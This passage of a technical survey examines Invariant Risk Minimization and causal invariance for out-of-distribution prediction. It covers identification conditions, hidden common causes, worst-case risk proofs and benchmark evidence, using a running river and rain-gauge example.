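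The rule b has the same problem if an instrument with a limited range records z in steps of 0.1, which makes the number of inputs finite. With the switching point at exactly 3, b agrees with the label 81.863% of the time in one environment and 81.859% in the other, so it fails the exact constraint. An analyst would need about 300 million observations per environment to reduce the sampling error to the size of this gap.

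For infinitely many inputs, Kamath and colleagues need uncountably many training environments even with an unrestricted classifier, and they don't know whether a finite number could be enough. The rule b shows that a finite number isn't enough in general. For any finite set of positive means of z, there is a b that is invariant across them, but it can't be invariant across all positive means. The Gaussian model is analytic in the mean of z, so if b's accuracy were constant over all positive means, it would have the same value at negative means. But the accuracy at a negative mean is one minus the accuracy at the corresponding positive mean, so the constant would have to be one half, and b would be useless.

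### Stronger assumptions for identification

In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) obtain a guarantee for nonlinear problems by making assumptions about how the inputs arise. In their model, hidden variables generate the input through the same process in every environment. Some of these variables are the parents of the target Y, and the mean of Y given its parents is stable across environments. The model has no further hidden common causes. Given Y and the environment, the hidden variables follow an exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian.

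Their method replaces the two-level program with three steps.

1. Fit a variational autoencoder, a neural network model that generates the inputs from hidden variables and infers the hidden variables from the inputs.
2. Find the parents of Y by testing pairs of hidden variables. Two causes of Y become more dependent once Y is known. For example, if the river is high after little rain, there was probably a lot of snowmelt.
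3. Fit a classifier on the parents alone. In a new environment, infer the parents from the input first.

With unlimited data, the first step recovers the hidden variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each. The predictor from the third step then has the lowest possible worst-case risk. This requires k + 1 combinations of target value and environment that differ enough, where k is the number of statistics that describe the exponential family. Each hidden variable contributes at least two statistics, so ten hidden variables require at least 21 combinations, which means at least 11 environments if the label is binary. A continuous target already supplies many values, and Lu and colleagues note that separate environments may then be unnecessary.

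Their experiments support the theory only weakly. In one variant of Example 1, Y equals X1 exactly, and a random neural network turns X1 and X2 into ten inputs. The noise in X2 has a standard deviation of 0.2 or 2 in training and 100 in testing. The method's squared error on the test data is 28, compared with 150 for IRM and 221 for ERM. But Y has variance 1, so always predicting zero would give an error of about 1.

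Montagna and Locatello's 2026 result also covers nonlinear mechanisms, but it requires data on the causal variables themselves, so it doesn't help when the data are pixels.

Other work adds conditions on the environments or on Φ. According to Kamath and colleagues, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* argues that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only if the environments overlap substantially. But overlap isn't sufficient, since the Gaussian environments that b exploits overlap everywhere.

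*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proves that out-of-distribution generalization requires much stronger restrictions on how the environments may differ in linear classification than in linear regression, and that invariance can be insufficient even under those restrictions. The difficulty arises when the invariant features determine the label completely. Suppose shape is 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and a background score lies between −1 and 1 in training. A rule that predicts the sign of shape + 0.5 × background makes no errors in any training environment. No classifier can do better, so the rule satisfies the IRM constraint under 0–1 loss, but it misclassifies a cow whose background score is −3.

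The paper's remedy is an information bottleneck, which limits how much information Φ may carry. In this example it would favor shape alone, because the sum of shape and background takes more values. The paper proves that, for linear models, the bottleneck helps in problems of this kind and preserves IRM's success where the invariant features leave some uncertainty about the label. It would probably do little against the predictor in Theorem 6.1, because that predictor lets the spurious features through for only a few training examples in a million.

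## What the solution says about causes and about worst-case error

Arjovsky and colleagues claim, without proof, that a predictor is invariant over all valid interventions if and only if it has the lowest possible worst-case risk over them, and if and only if it is the mean of Y given Y's parents. If the program returns a predictor that is invariant across every environment in E_all, not only the training ones, that predictor would therefore have both properties. For squared error, all these links have short proofs, but the proofs need assumptions that often fail, such as the absence of hidden common causes.

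### From invariance to the parents

Let g give the mean of Y for each value of Y's parents. Valid interventions preserve this mean, so among examples with the same value of g, the mean of Y equals that value in every environment. The predictor g is therefore invariant.

The converse follows from environments that fix every input variable. For example, an intervention can hold rainfall at 10 and jam the gauge at −3. This intervention is valid because it doesn't change the equation for Y, and the mean river level is 10. Only one input occurs in this environment, so an invariant predictor must return 10 for it. E_all contains such an environment for every possible input, so an invariant predictor must agree with g everywhere.

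The argument requires that the inputs include all the parents of Y and that the classifier can output any constant. With a linear w that has no constant term, the zero predictor is also invariant across all of E_all. The argument doesn't help determine how many training environments are needed, because it uses one environment for each possible input.

### One predictor, several sets of variables

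Different sets of variables may give the same unique predictor. In the river example, suppose there is a second rain gauge with reading X3 = X1 + noise of variance 1. X3 is not an effect of the river level, and it adds no information about the river once X1 is known. The mean of Y given both X1 and X3 is therefore X1, so the pair passes the check, as X1 alone does. The same holds for any variable that is not a descendant of Y, provided there are no hidden common causes.

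An analyst who looked at which inputs Φ keeps could therefore mistake the second rain gauge for a cause. Checking the finished rule instead avoids the mistake in this linear case, because that rule gives the gauge a weight of zero.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* describes all the sets of variables that pass. Like ICP, it compares the whole distribution of Y given each set, and it assumes that no environment changes the mechanism of Y or the distribution of its noise. Its main theorem adds two conditions on the environments:

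- **Descendant activation:** every set that contains a descendant of Y fails the comparison between some two environments.
- **Parent activation:** every set that lacks a parent of Y fails the comparison between some two environments.

The sets that pass are then exactly those that contain all the parents and no descendants. The set of parents is the smallest of these and equals their intersection.

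Parent activation alone is enough for the last sentence to hold, because it forces every passing set to contain all the parents, and the set of parents always passes. Descendant activation only excludes larger sets that contain effects of Y. A search for the smallest passing set doesn't need descendant activation, but IRM does, which is why IRM kept the river gauge when only the variance of rainfall changed.

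The paper suggests achieving parent activation by shifting each parent in some environment, as long as the shift isn't cancelled out. This condition matters if, for example, a river gauge has no error. The river level then equals the reading however the rain changes, so the gauge and rainfall each pass on their own, and the two sets share no variable. An intervention on the gauge would resolve this. Parent activation can also fail if the mechanism saturates. For example, if a river stops rising once it overflows its banks, changes in rainfall beyond that point have no detectable effect.

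Whether variables can be added to an invariant set depends on which interventions are allowed. The definition of Arjovsky and colleagues lets an intervention give a variable new parents, provided the graph stays acyclic. For example, someone could connect the second rain gauge, X3, to the river, making it an effect of Y. A set that includes X3, such as the pair of X1 and X3, is therefore not invariant across the full E_all, although it is invariant across the environments where the wiring is intact.

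### How well the smallest set can be found

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* tests its theorem on simulated data from five environments, with eight inputs, three of which are parents of Y. The table gives the average rates over eight random models.

| Result | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accepts the parents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Test rejects sets with only some of the parents | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
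| Test accepts the parents plus one non-descendant | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Test rejects single descendants | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Test accepts the parents and no smaller set | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The third row confirms that more than one set passes. The last row is lower than the others because it requires dozens of correct decisions at once.

The task is much harder with 1,000 inputs and four parents. The method first screens the inputs for association with Y, then tests subsets of the rest in order of size. At n = 2,000, it found exactly the right set in 38% of runs. Its average overlap with the true set (shared variables divided by all variables in either set) was 0.50, the same as for linear ICP. Screening alone had a higher overlap, 0.62, but included an average of one false cause per run. Taking the intersection of all passing sets lowered the overlap to 0.41 and produced no false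 causes, though at n = 1,000 it produced 0.38 per run. As with ICP, the protection against false causes holds only when the test accepts the true parents.

A linear model trained with the IRM penalty selected four variables per run, and none was a cause. The comparison puts IRM at a disadvantage because it used only five environments, far fewer than the linear theorem requires for 1,000 inputs.

The test of invariance is a weak point. Large interventions expose unstable relations, but they also move the environments into different regions of the input space, so a test can reject invariance because the inputs differ, even when the mechanism is the same. At a nominal error rate of 5%, one standard test rejected the true parents in 97% to 100% of runs, depending on the mechanism. The test the paper adopts rejected them in 6% to 9%, but it detected an added descendant only 28% of the time. This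 low detection rate matters little for a search that stops at the smallest passing set, but a program that selects for low risk would often accept the descendant because it improves the prediction.

### Identification in a linear Gaussian model

Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, give explicit conditions for a linear Gaussian model. Some inputs affect Y through coefficients shared by all environments, and the others depend on Y in ways that may differ between environments. The set of inputs with shared coefficients is identifiable if every rival set is ruled out by the condition that applies to it:

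- If the rival set omits some true causes, their total contribution to Y must differ in mean or variance between two environments.
- If the rival set adds spurious inputs to the true causes, the sum of α²/σ² over the added inputs must differ between two environments. Here α is the effect of Y on the input, and σ² is the variance of the input's noise.
- If the rival set omits some causes and adds spurious inputs, the spurious inputs must not be able to compensate exactly for the missing causes in every environment.

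The sum of α²/σ² measures how precisely the added inputs track Y. For the river gauge, α and σ² are both 1, so the sum is 1 however much the rain varies, but it would change if the gauge became noisier. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Crossing the wires changes α from 1 to −1 and leaves the sum at 1, but the regression on both inputs still changes visibly.

Zhang and colleagues have a more causal target than IRM's because they also require the invariant inputs to be independent of the noise in Y. This requirement is meant to exclude variables, such as downstream readouts in a biological system, that can have a stable relation to Y without being part of its mechanism.

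Irrelevant inputs cause the same ambiguity as the second rain gauge. If an input has no relation to Y in any environment, adding it to the invariant set changes nothing, so the data can't determine its role. In the Bayesian method of Zhang and colleagues, the choice then depends on the prior. Treating an input as invariant takes one coefficient, while treating it as spurious takes one per environment. With a wide prior on the spurious coefficients, the method therefore favors "invariant" more strongly as the number of environments grows. For this reason, they add a feature-selection step that removes the irrelevant inputs afterward.

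### Hidden common causes

So far every common cause of the inputs and Y has been among the inputs. Now suppose that warm fronts both bring rain and melt snow upstream. Write H for the strength of the front, which nobody records:

- X1 = H + U, where U is the rest of the rain
- Y = X1 + H + N
- X2 = Y + M

H and N have variance 10, and M has variance 1. U has variance 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second.

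An extra unit of rain still raises the river by one unit. But rain is also a sign of a warm front, which raises the river by melting snow, so the slope of Y on X1 is 1.5 in the first environment and 1.33 in the second. If cloud seeding determined the rain, the slope would be 1. The mean of Y given rainfall changes across these cases, although the mechanism of Y stays the same. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, point out more generally that an intervention on X preserves the distribution of Y given X and H, but can change the distribution of Y given X alone.

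So rainfall fails the invariance check, and the rule Y = X1 is infeasible. The program with a linear classifier still has a solution. Writing the rule as aX1 + bX2, the scaling condition in an environment where U has variance u is

a(20 + u) + b(50 + u) = a²(10 + u) + 2ab(20 + u) + b²(51 + u).

For this to hold at both values of u, a + b must be 0 or 1. The feasible rule with the lowest risk is approximately 0.03X1 + 0.97X2, at 0.96 in both environments. IRM therefore selects a rule that relies almost entirely on the gauge. Collecting more environments that differ only in u doesn't help, because the rule satisfies the condition for every u. If someone crosses the gauge's wires in the first environment, this rule's risk rises to about 230, compared with 20 for Y = X1.

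Interventions on the gauge would eliminate this rule but wouldn't make rainfall feasible. Arjovsky and colleagues include hidden common causes in their simulations and call them a form of misspecification. The term is accurate because their definition of a structural equation model requires independent noise.

Christiansen and colleagues also show that an effect of Y can be rewritten as an input that shares a hidden cause with Y. In the original river model, the noise in Y can be renamed H. The gauge reading is then X1 + H + M, a function of rainfall, H and the gauge's own error, with no arrow from the river to the gauge. The rewritten model gives the same distribution of the data as the original, even when someone shifts the gauge reading. It is therefore impossible to tell from those data whether the gauge responds to the river or only shares a cause with it. This matters for identifying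 causes but not for prediction.

### What a cause is when the input is a picture

Pixels don't cause one another, so Arjovsky and colleagues treat stable correlations in pictures as a proxy for causal relations in the scene. They hope IRM can recover variables closer to those relations.

The proof that an invariant predictor equals g still applies if each picture fully determines the parents of Y. The interventions are then changes to the scene, such as moving the cow to a beach. But the result is one prediction per picture, not a list of causes. If the label depends on an animal's horns and hide only through a combined score, a representation that outputs the score is feasible and gives the best prediction, but we can't tell from it that the label has two causes.

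A picture may also not determine the parents. If a fence hides half the animal, the best guess about the hidden half depends on which animals are common in that country. The mean label given the picture can then change between countries, even though the relation between the whole animal and the label is the same everywhere. The hidden half plays the same role as the unrecorded snowmelt in the earlier river example.

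Whether a feature counts as a cause also depends on which interventions one considers. In the earlier example of an X-ray and a biopsy, a tumor's shadow may predict the biopsy result equally well in all hospitals. Retouching the image to remove the shadow doesn't change the biopsy result, so the shadow is not a cause of it. An invariant predictor that uses the shadow is reliable for new hospitals, but its reliability doesn't imply that changing the image would change the biopsy result.

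### Why the mean given the parents has the lowest worst-case risk

Let P be the parents of Y and Z the remaining inputs. For the part of the claim about worst-case error, the proof assumes squared error and compares any predictor f(P, Z) with g(P).

1. Take any environment and construct a second one, with the same joint distribution of P and Y, in which Z is noise independent of both.
2. In the second environment, fix Z at some value z. Then f(P, z) depends only on P, and no function of P has a lower squared error than g(P). Averaging over z, the risk of f is at least the risk of g.
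3. Since g ignores Z, its risk is the same in both environments.

So for every environment there is another in which f has at least as high a risk as g has in the first. The worst-case risk of f is therefore no lower than that of g. In the original river example, the second environment is the one with the disconnected gauge. If the noise in Y is also as large as allowed, Y = X1 has its highest possible risk there, and no rule can do better.

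The result goes back to Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give essentially this proof and credit them for it. The proof uses only the stable relation between P and Y, so P could be any set of inputs whose relation to Y is stable, as long as the environments include every distribution that preserves that relation.

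For the claim by Arjovsky and colleagues to hold, the converse must also be true, that only g has the lowest worst-case risk. In the second environment, the risk of f exceeds that of g by the average of (f − g)². If the noise in Y can reach its maximum variance regardless of the inputs, some environment has both that variance and inputs on which f and g differ, so the worst-case risk of f is strictly higher than that of g.

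This converse fails for a binary Y, because the mean then determines the variance. Suppose Y is 1 or −1, with Y = 1 having probability 0.75 for one shape and Y = −1 having probability 0.9 for another. The means are 0.5 and −0.8, and the variances are 0.75 and 0.36. The risk of g is highest, at 0.75, in the environment that contains only the first shape. A predictor that returns −0.2 instead of −0.8 for the second shape has a risk of 0.72 on that shape, so its worst-case risk is also 0.75, which is the lowest possible, even though the predictor is not invariant.

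### How much the worst case depends on the interventions

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues emphasize that their theorem assumes the stable relation also holds in the test environment. The training data can't confirm this assumption, and they believe nobody can say anything useful about an unseen environment without one like it.

They also compare average errors, which matter more to an analyst who doesn't expect an adversary. In their model, each environment has its own coefficient for the effect of Y on a spurious input. They prove that predicting from the stable inputs gives a lower average error than pooling if these coefficients vary around zero, or if they vary enough around some other value.

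In the river example, suppose that the gauge in new places reads γY + M, where γ has mean 1 and variance v. At s = 10, the ERM rule from the start of the report has an average risk of 0.92 + 17.6v, while the causal rule, Y = X1, has a risk of 10. The causal rule is therefore better on average only when v is above about 0.52, which means the gauge's sensitivity has a standard deviation above about 0.72. Most real gauges are more consistent than that, so the case for the causal rule depends on the possibility of a serious failure.

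With a hidden common cause, the rule with the lowest worst-case risk need not be invariant. In the warm-front example with rainfall as the only input, the error of Y = X1 is H + N, which has variance 20 however the rain varies. If the rain can be made arbitrarily heavy, any other linear rule has unlimited risk, so Y = X1 has the lowest worst-case risk among linear rules. Yet the best slope changes between environments, so this rule is not invariant in IRM's sense. Christiansen and colleagues prove in general that the causal function has the lowest worst-case risk over all interventions on the inputs, even with hidden variables.

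They add that this need not be true if the interventions are bounded. If the variance of U must lie between 10 and 20, the rule Y = 1.33X1 has a worst-case risk of 16.7, against 20 for the causal rule. The first rule does better because it uses the information that rain gives about melting snow, which helps as long as rain and warm fronts stay related.

According to *Boosted Control Functions* (2023), most existing methods for prediction with hidden common causes require the causal effect to be identifiable. One way to find the causal function is to compare risks instead of optimal classifiers, as Wang and colleagues do. With rainfall as the only input, Y = X1 is the only linear rule whose risk is the same at both values of u. Christiansen and colleagues instead use a variable that affects the inputs but is independent of the hidden causes. They prove that when interventions push the inputs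 outside their training range, one needs strong assumptions about the causal function, for example that it continues in a straight line.

### When the two-level program minimizes worst-case risk

The proof above compares predictors but doesn't establish which one the program returns. Invariance across E_all guarantees only that w remains the best classifier on Φ. The risk of that classifier can still rise, as it does for Y = X1 when the river becomes noisier. Arjovsky and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they argue that low training error together with invariance across E_all leads to low error across E_all.

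Toyota and Fukumizu prove a result about the program itself. They split the inputs into a stable part and a remainder. Their E_all contains every distribution in which Y has one given conditional distribution on the stable part. They search over continuous Φ and w, and require the whole distribution of Y given Φ to be the same in every training environment. For squared error, every solution of the program then has the lowest possible worst-case risk if four conditions hold:

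- Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across E_all.
- The training environments together cover all possible values of the stable part.
- Φ has more outputs than the stable part has dimensions.
- The conditional density of Y given the stable part is continuous.

For cross-entropy, they replace the last condition with the requirement that at least two labels be possible at every value of the stable part.

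The main step is to show that an invariant Φ can depend only on the stable part. Suppose Φ distinguishes two gauge readings, A and B, at the same rainfall. In one environment, someone fixes the rainfall at that amount and rigs the gauge to read A when the river is high and B when it is low. In another, the readings are reversed. Reading A then implies a high river in one environment and a low river in the other, so Φ is not invariant. Every feasible predictor is therefore a function of the stable part, and the best such function is g.

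The theorem does not cover Example 1, because the noise in Y changes between its environments. Suppose instead that the noise always has variance 10 and only the variance of rainfall changes. Gaussian rainfall can take any value, the density of Y is continuous, and the analyst can give Φ two outputs. One output would be enough to carry rainfall, but the theorem requires more than one. The only condition that fails is that training invariances hold everywhere, because the rule that uses both inputs is invariant in training but not in every environment.

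This condition is the most demanding, and Toyota and Fukumizu leave it to future research to find which training environments satisfy it in their setting. Their theorem shows that, once the right invariances can be identified from the training environments, the program reaches the lowest worst-case risk without requiring a linear model or a particular causal graph, but it doesn't solve the problem of too few environments.

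### Two invariant predictors with different worst cases

Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments in which training reveals all the invariances correctly and the program still picks the wrong predictor. The inputs X1 and X2 are independent and take the values −1, 0 and 1, and Y is −1 or 1. A number θ between −1/6 and 1/3 determines the environment:

- X1 takes each of its three values with probability 1/3.
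- X2 is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, and −1 or 1 with probability 1/3 − θ each.
- The mean of Y given both inputs is 0.3(X1 + X2) plus a correction that depends on θ.

The correction averages to zero given either input alone, so in every environment the mean of Y is 0.3X1 given X1 and 0.3X2 given X2. Both rules are therefore invariant, but a rule that uses both inputs is not, because the mean of Y given both depends on θ. When both inputs are 1, it is 0.66 at θ = −0.1 and 0.43 at θ = 0.2. Kamath and colleagues prove that no invariant predictor uses more than one of the inputs, and that almost any two training environments are enough to identify exactly the predictors that are invariant across the whole family.

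Kamath and colleagues use half the squared error, and Y² is always 1, so the risk of 0.3X1 is ½(1 − 0.09E[X1²]). Since E[X1²] = 2/3, this is 0.47. E[X2²] is 2/3 − 2θ, so the risk of 0.3X2 is 0.47 + 0.09θ.

| θ | Risk of 0.3X1 | Risk of 0.3X2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.470 | 0.461 |
| −0.05 | 0.470 | 0.466 |
| 0.20 | 0.470 | 0.488 |
| Close to 1/3 | 0.470 | close to 0.500 |

If every training environment has a negative θ, the program selects 0.3X2. But as θ approaches 1/3, X2 is almost always zero, so the rule becomes useless and its risk approaches 0.50. 0.3X1 has the lower worst-case risk over this family. The difference is small in absolute terms, but adding more training environments with negative θ would never correct the selection.

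This is consistent with the minimax proof, which requires environments that the family lacks. To show that 0.3X1 is at least as good as 0.3X2 in the worst case, the proof uses an environment in which X2 is pure noise and Y keeps its relation to X1. No value of θ produces such an environment. If the family included one, 0.3X2 would no longer be invariant, and the program would have only one useful predictor to find. The same environment belongs to the E_all of Toyota and Fukumizu if X1 is the stable part, so their condition on training invariances fails here.

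The data are consistent with two causal readings. In the first, X1 is the only parent of Y, and X2 is an effect of both, with a mechanism that changes with θ. In the second, X2 is the only parent and X1 is the effect. Every value of θ is a valid intervention under either reading, so the data don't show that X1 is the cause or that IRM has chosen a spurious feature.

The readings differ in which further interventions are valid. If X1 is the parent, someone could disconnect X2 and hold it at 1, which gives 0.3X2 a risk of 0.545, while the risk of 0.3X1 never exceeds 0.5. If X2 is the parent, these risks are swapped, and the program's solution, 0.3X2, is safer. An analyst could rule out that X2 is the parent by observing an environment in which X2 has lost its relation to Y but X1 has kept its own. Adding that environment to the training set would make the program return 0.3X1.

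## Tests on simulated and real data

### The 2019 simulation

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on an enlarged version of Example 1, with ten causes of Y in place of rainfall and ten effects in place of the gauge. A number e sets the noise level in each environment. The three training environments had e = 0.2, 2 and 5, and each experiment drew 1,000 samples from them. Three binary choices gave eight setups:

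- A ten-dimensional hidden common cause is present or absent.
- The noise in Y has variance e² and the noise in the effects has variance 1, or the other way round. (The paper calls the first case homoskedastic in Y and the second heteroskedastic, which looks like a mix-up.)
- The analyst sees the 20 features themselves or an orthogonal mixture of them.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* compared IRM with ERM and ICP by the squared error of the estimated weights on the causes and the size of the weights on the effects, which should be zero. Both were measured after undoing any mixing. IRM had the most accurate weights in every setup, and in most of them it was orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM. ICP rejected most features, so it made small errors on the effects and large ones on the causes. ICP's assumptions hold in only one of the eight setups (no hidden cause, constant noise in Y, no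 mixing), which put it at a disadvantage.

For 20 inputs and a representation of rank 10, the linear theorem requires 13 environments, but the simulation had three. One of these, e = 5, was used to choose the penalty weight, so if it was held out of training, the fit used only two. Ten more environments of the same kind would not have satisfied the theorem, because it also requires the gradients at any given rule to span more than ten dimensions. Every noise variance in the simulation is either constant or equal to e², so these gradients are combinations of the same two vectors and span at most two dimensions.

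Even so, the exact program can solve some of these setups with two environments. Take the case with no hidden cause and variance e² for the noise in Y. Write the rule as a·X1 + b·X2, where a and b now hold ten coefficients each. Everything scales with e except the noise in the effects, so the risk is

e²Q(a, b) + |b|²,

where Q is the same function in every environment. If Q′ is the rate at which Q changes when the whole rule is scaled up, the invariance condition is e²Q′ + 2|b|² = 0. Two different values of e can satisfy this only if Q′ = 0 and b = 0. One equation therefore removes all ten effects at once, and the rule with the lowest risk among those that remain is the causal one.

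This depends on the design. If the noise in the effects varies instead, some rules that use the effects are also feasible, and the coefficients determine which feasible rule has the lowest risk. With a hidden common cause, the causal rule may not be feasible, as in the warm-front example.

The simulation therefore shows that few environments can be enough when they expose every effect, but it doesn't test the theorem. It also provides little evidence about the exact program on sampled data, because it used the penalized version. In Example 1, errors of 1% in two slopes led the exact program to put a weight of 0.47 on the gauge, and errors of 3% are typical with 1,000 observations.

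### Varying the number of environments

In the simulation by Rosenfeld and colleagues described earlier, IRM clearly outperformed ERM only when there were more training environments than spurious features. They tested each predictor on new environments from the same distribution as the training ones, then on the same data with the spurious means reversed. With too few training environments, IRM predicted well in the first test but failed in the second, so the first test alone would not have revealed the problem.

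They got these results with a single penalty weight and learning rate, which they searched for until all five runs performed reasonably. Without reversed test data, it would be hard to know when to stop searching.

Aubin and colleagues proposed a broader set of linear problems as "unit tests". Example 1 is the regression problem above, with five causes and five effects. In Example 2, the label depends only on whether the animal is a cow or a camel, and the background matches the animal in 95%, 97% or 99% of cases, depending on the environment. The animal features are a hundred times smaller than the background features. Example 3 resembles the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The label shifts the invariant features slightly and the spurious features strongly, and the direction of the spurious shift differs between environments. Each problem also has a version in which a random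 rotation mixes the features.

The table gives the errors in three environments after shuffling the spurious features across the test examples. The oracle is a predictor trained on data shuffled in the same way.

| Problem | ERM | IRM penalty | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 (squared error) | 1.62, 14.25, 24.22 | 0.20, 11.98, 21.27 | 0.05, 11.27, 19.93 |
| Example 2 (error rate) | 40%, 47%, 40% | 43%, 50%, 42% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
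| Example 3 (error rate) | 48%, 48%, 47% | 49%, 49%, 48% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

IRM comes close to the oracle only on Example 1. Its results there did not get worse when Aubin and colleagues added more effects, which the equation b = 0 predicts.

IRM fails on Example 3 because there are too few environments. When Aubin and colleagues varied the number of environments from two to ten, IRM approached the best possible error at about six, one more than the number of spurious features. This fits the theory well. The spurious features have the same variance in every environment, so the invariance condition requires b·μ_e to be the same for every training mean μ_e. With six means in five dimensions, this is generally possible only if b = 0, but with three, many other values of b also meet the condition. The earlier analysis needed d_e + 2 environments instead of d_e + 1 because it allowed the variances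 to differ.

The failure on Example 2 has a different cause. The animal features determine the label, so a rule that uses them alone is invariant and can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero. ERM and IRM should both find this rule, but it needs very large weights, which gradient descent is slow to reach. A rule that uses only the background would have error rates of 42.8%, 50% and 42.2% after shuffling, and IRM's error rates are almost exactly the same.

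The procedure may also understate how well the penalty can perform. Aubin and colleagues chose among 20 random settings by their error on validation data in which the spurious features were still predictive, which favors settings that rely on those features.

Later papers have used the tests selectively. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) skips Example 1 because the full distribution of Y given its causes changes in that example. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) constructs variants of Example 3 because the original violates an assumption of one of its methods. Both choices are reasonable, but they make a good score on the remaining problems weaker evidence of how a method will perform on data whose structure is unknown.

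### Causal features on real data

In a simulation the causal relation is stable by construction. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether knowing the causes helps on real data. They took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a training domain and a different test domain. They consulted research on each subject and sorted the features into groups:

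- **Causal** features almost certainly affect the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- **Arguably causal** features include these, plus any that plausibly affect the target or both affect it and respond to it.
- **Anticausal** features are almost certainly effects of the target.

For diabetes, the domains were racial groups and the data had 25 features. Four were causal (sex, education, marital status and former smoking), and 17 were arguably causal, including obesity and diet. Six, such as high blood pressure, were anticausal. Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model on each group, tuned each over 50 trials, and selected models by accuracy in the training domain.

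In all 16 tasks, models with all features were more accurate than those with only causal features, both in the training domain and in the new one. Their accuracy dropped no more between the two domains than that of the causal models. Adding anticausal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. The differences vary widely between tasks, with the plotted accuracies in the new domain spanning about one percentage point for diabetes and about 20 for income. IRM needs at least two training domains, so it could run on only eight tasks. It typically did about as well as ordinary models restricted to causal or arguably causal features.

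Nastl and Hardt say that this doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees the lowest error in the worst case over large interventions. Each task has one test domain, which may not resemble the worst case. In the river example, the gauge is a better predictor than rainfall wherever the gauge still works. Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data, and that the burden of proof is now on those who recommend causal methods.

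Their causal groups are also incomplete. For two hospital tasks, they selected five causal features out of 7,491. A regression on only some of the parents may be unstable, as in the example of the unrecorded snowmelt. The result is therefore more informative about the features experts can select in practice than about the full set of parents.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied to Nastl and Hardt by checking which features had shifted. They took the three tasks with the largest gaps and marked the causal features in Nastl and Hardt's plots of "concept shift", the change in a feature's relation to the target. Many causal features, including place of birth and race in the income task, were among those that had shifted most, while many non-causal features had barely shifted. A model with all features should perform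 best under these conditions, because the relations it uses are stable.

They infer that Nastl and Hardt either misjudged the causes or lacked data on hidden ones. A third possibility is that the other parents of Y shifted. The theory predicts a stable relation between Y and all its parents together, so the relation between Y and any single parent can shift when the others do. Place of birth could therefore still be a cause of income despite its large shift.

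Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data from y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise, where x is the causal feature and r the non-causal ones. They trained the models with s = 1. The model with all features did better than the causal model at s = 1, but worse when s was reversed to −1. However, r appears in the equation that produces y, so by the usual definition it is also a cause of y, and changing s changes the mechanism of y. The simulation shows the undisputed point that stable features are better than unstable ones, but it doesn't show whether the causes are the stable ones.

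The reply still helps explain the failure. These benchmarks mostly lack the shift in spurious features that causal methods guard against, and the supposed causes are not reliably stable. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) uses the same datasets and causal labels to test whether an invariance-based method selects causal features. The method tends to keep selecting them as the model grows, while its non-causal counterpart can stop doing so. However, the paper uses the original training and test domains as its two environments, so it doesn't test prediction in a new one.

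Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ERM often beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks. The training environments are usually not enough to identify the invariant features, and even when they are, those features may predict poorly in the new environment. The paper studies the case where an analyst also has a few labeled examples from the new environment and several candidate feature sets, such as the causes alone and the causes plus a symptom that may have shifted.

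For linear regression, they prove that their method can use the new examples to pick out the best candidate if its risk is lower than the others' by at least about log(k)/n, where k is the number of candidates and n the number of new examples. This also requires enough training data and a limited shift in the inputs. Ordinary cross-validation may need a difference of about 1/√n. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 100 new examples with their method and 10,000 with cross-validation. Below their limit, no algorithm can reliably exploit the candidates.

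In the river example, the ERM rule is far better than Y = X1 if the gauge works and far worse if its wires are crossed. A few dozen measurements of the river at the new station would show which rule to use, so there would be no need to plan for the worst case.

Zhou and colleagues tested IRM on two image benchmarks with a known spurious cue, CelebA (hair color, with gender as the cue) and Waterbirds (type of bird, with the background as the cue). They report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst. Increasing the diversity of environments from what they call low to high raised this accuracy for IRM from 82% to 90% on CelebA and from 74% to 86% on Waterbirds.

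They take this as support for using diverse environments, but ERM gained more, rising from 76% to 89% and from 68% to 84%. This is probably because their "high diversity" setting also removes the bias shared by the environments, which makes the problem easier for any method. On Colored MNIST, IRM beat ERM by 61% to 54% even when the environments did not differ. The exact IRM program would be the same as ERM in that case, so the penalty must have helped in some other way.

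### Telling the failures apart

When a predictor trained with IRM does badly in a new environment, the optimizer may have failed, there may have been too few training environments, or the assumption of invariance may be false. It makes sense to check the optimizer first, because that requires only the training data.

With squared error, a predictor can be checked by regressing Y on its output separately in each training environment. For a feasible linear predictor, the slope is 1 in every environment. For the ERM rule in Example 1, the slopes are 0.985 and 1.008, so close to 1 that detecting the difference takes a thousand or more observations per environment. If the slopes clearly differ from 1, the optimizer has failed or the penalty is too weak. The optimizer has also failed if the slopes are right but another feasible predictor has a lower training risk, as in Example 2 of the unit tests.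 Useful predictors to compare against are a regression on the suspected causes and the results of other random starts.

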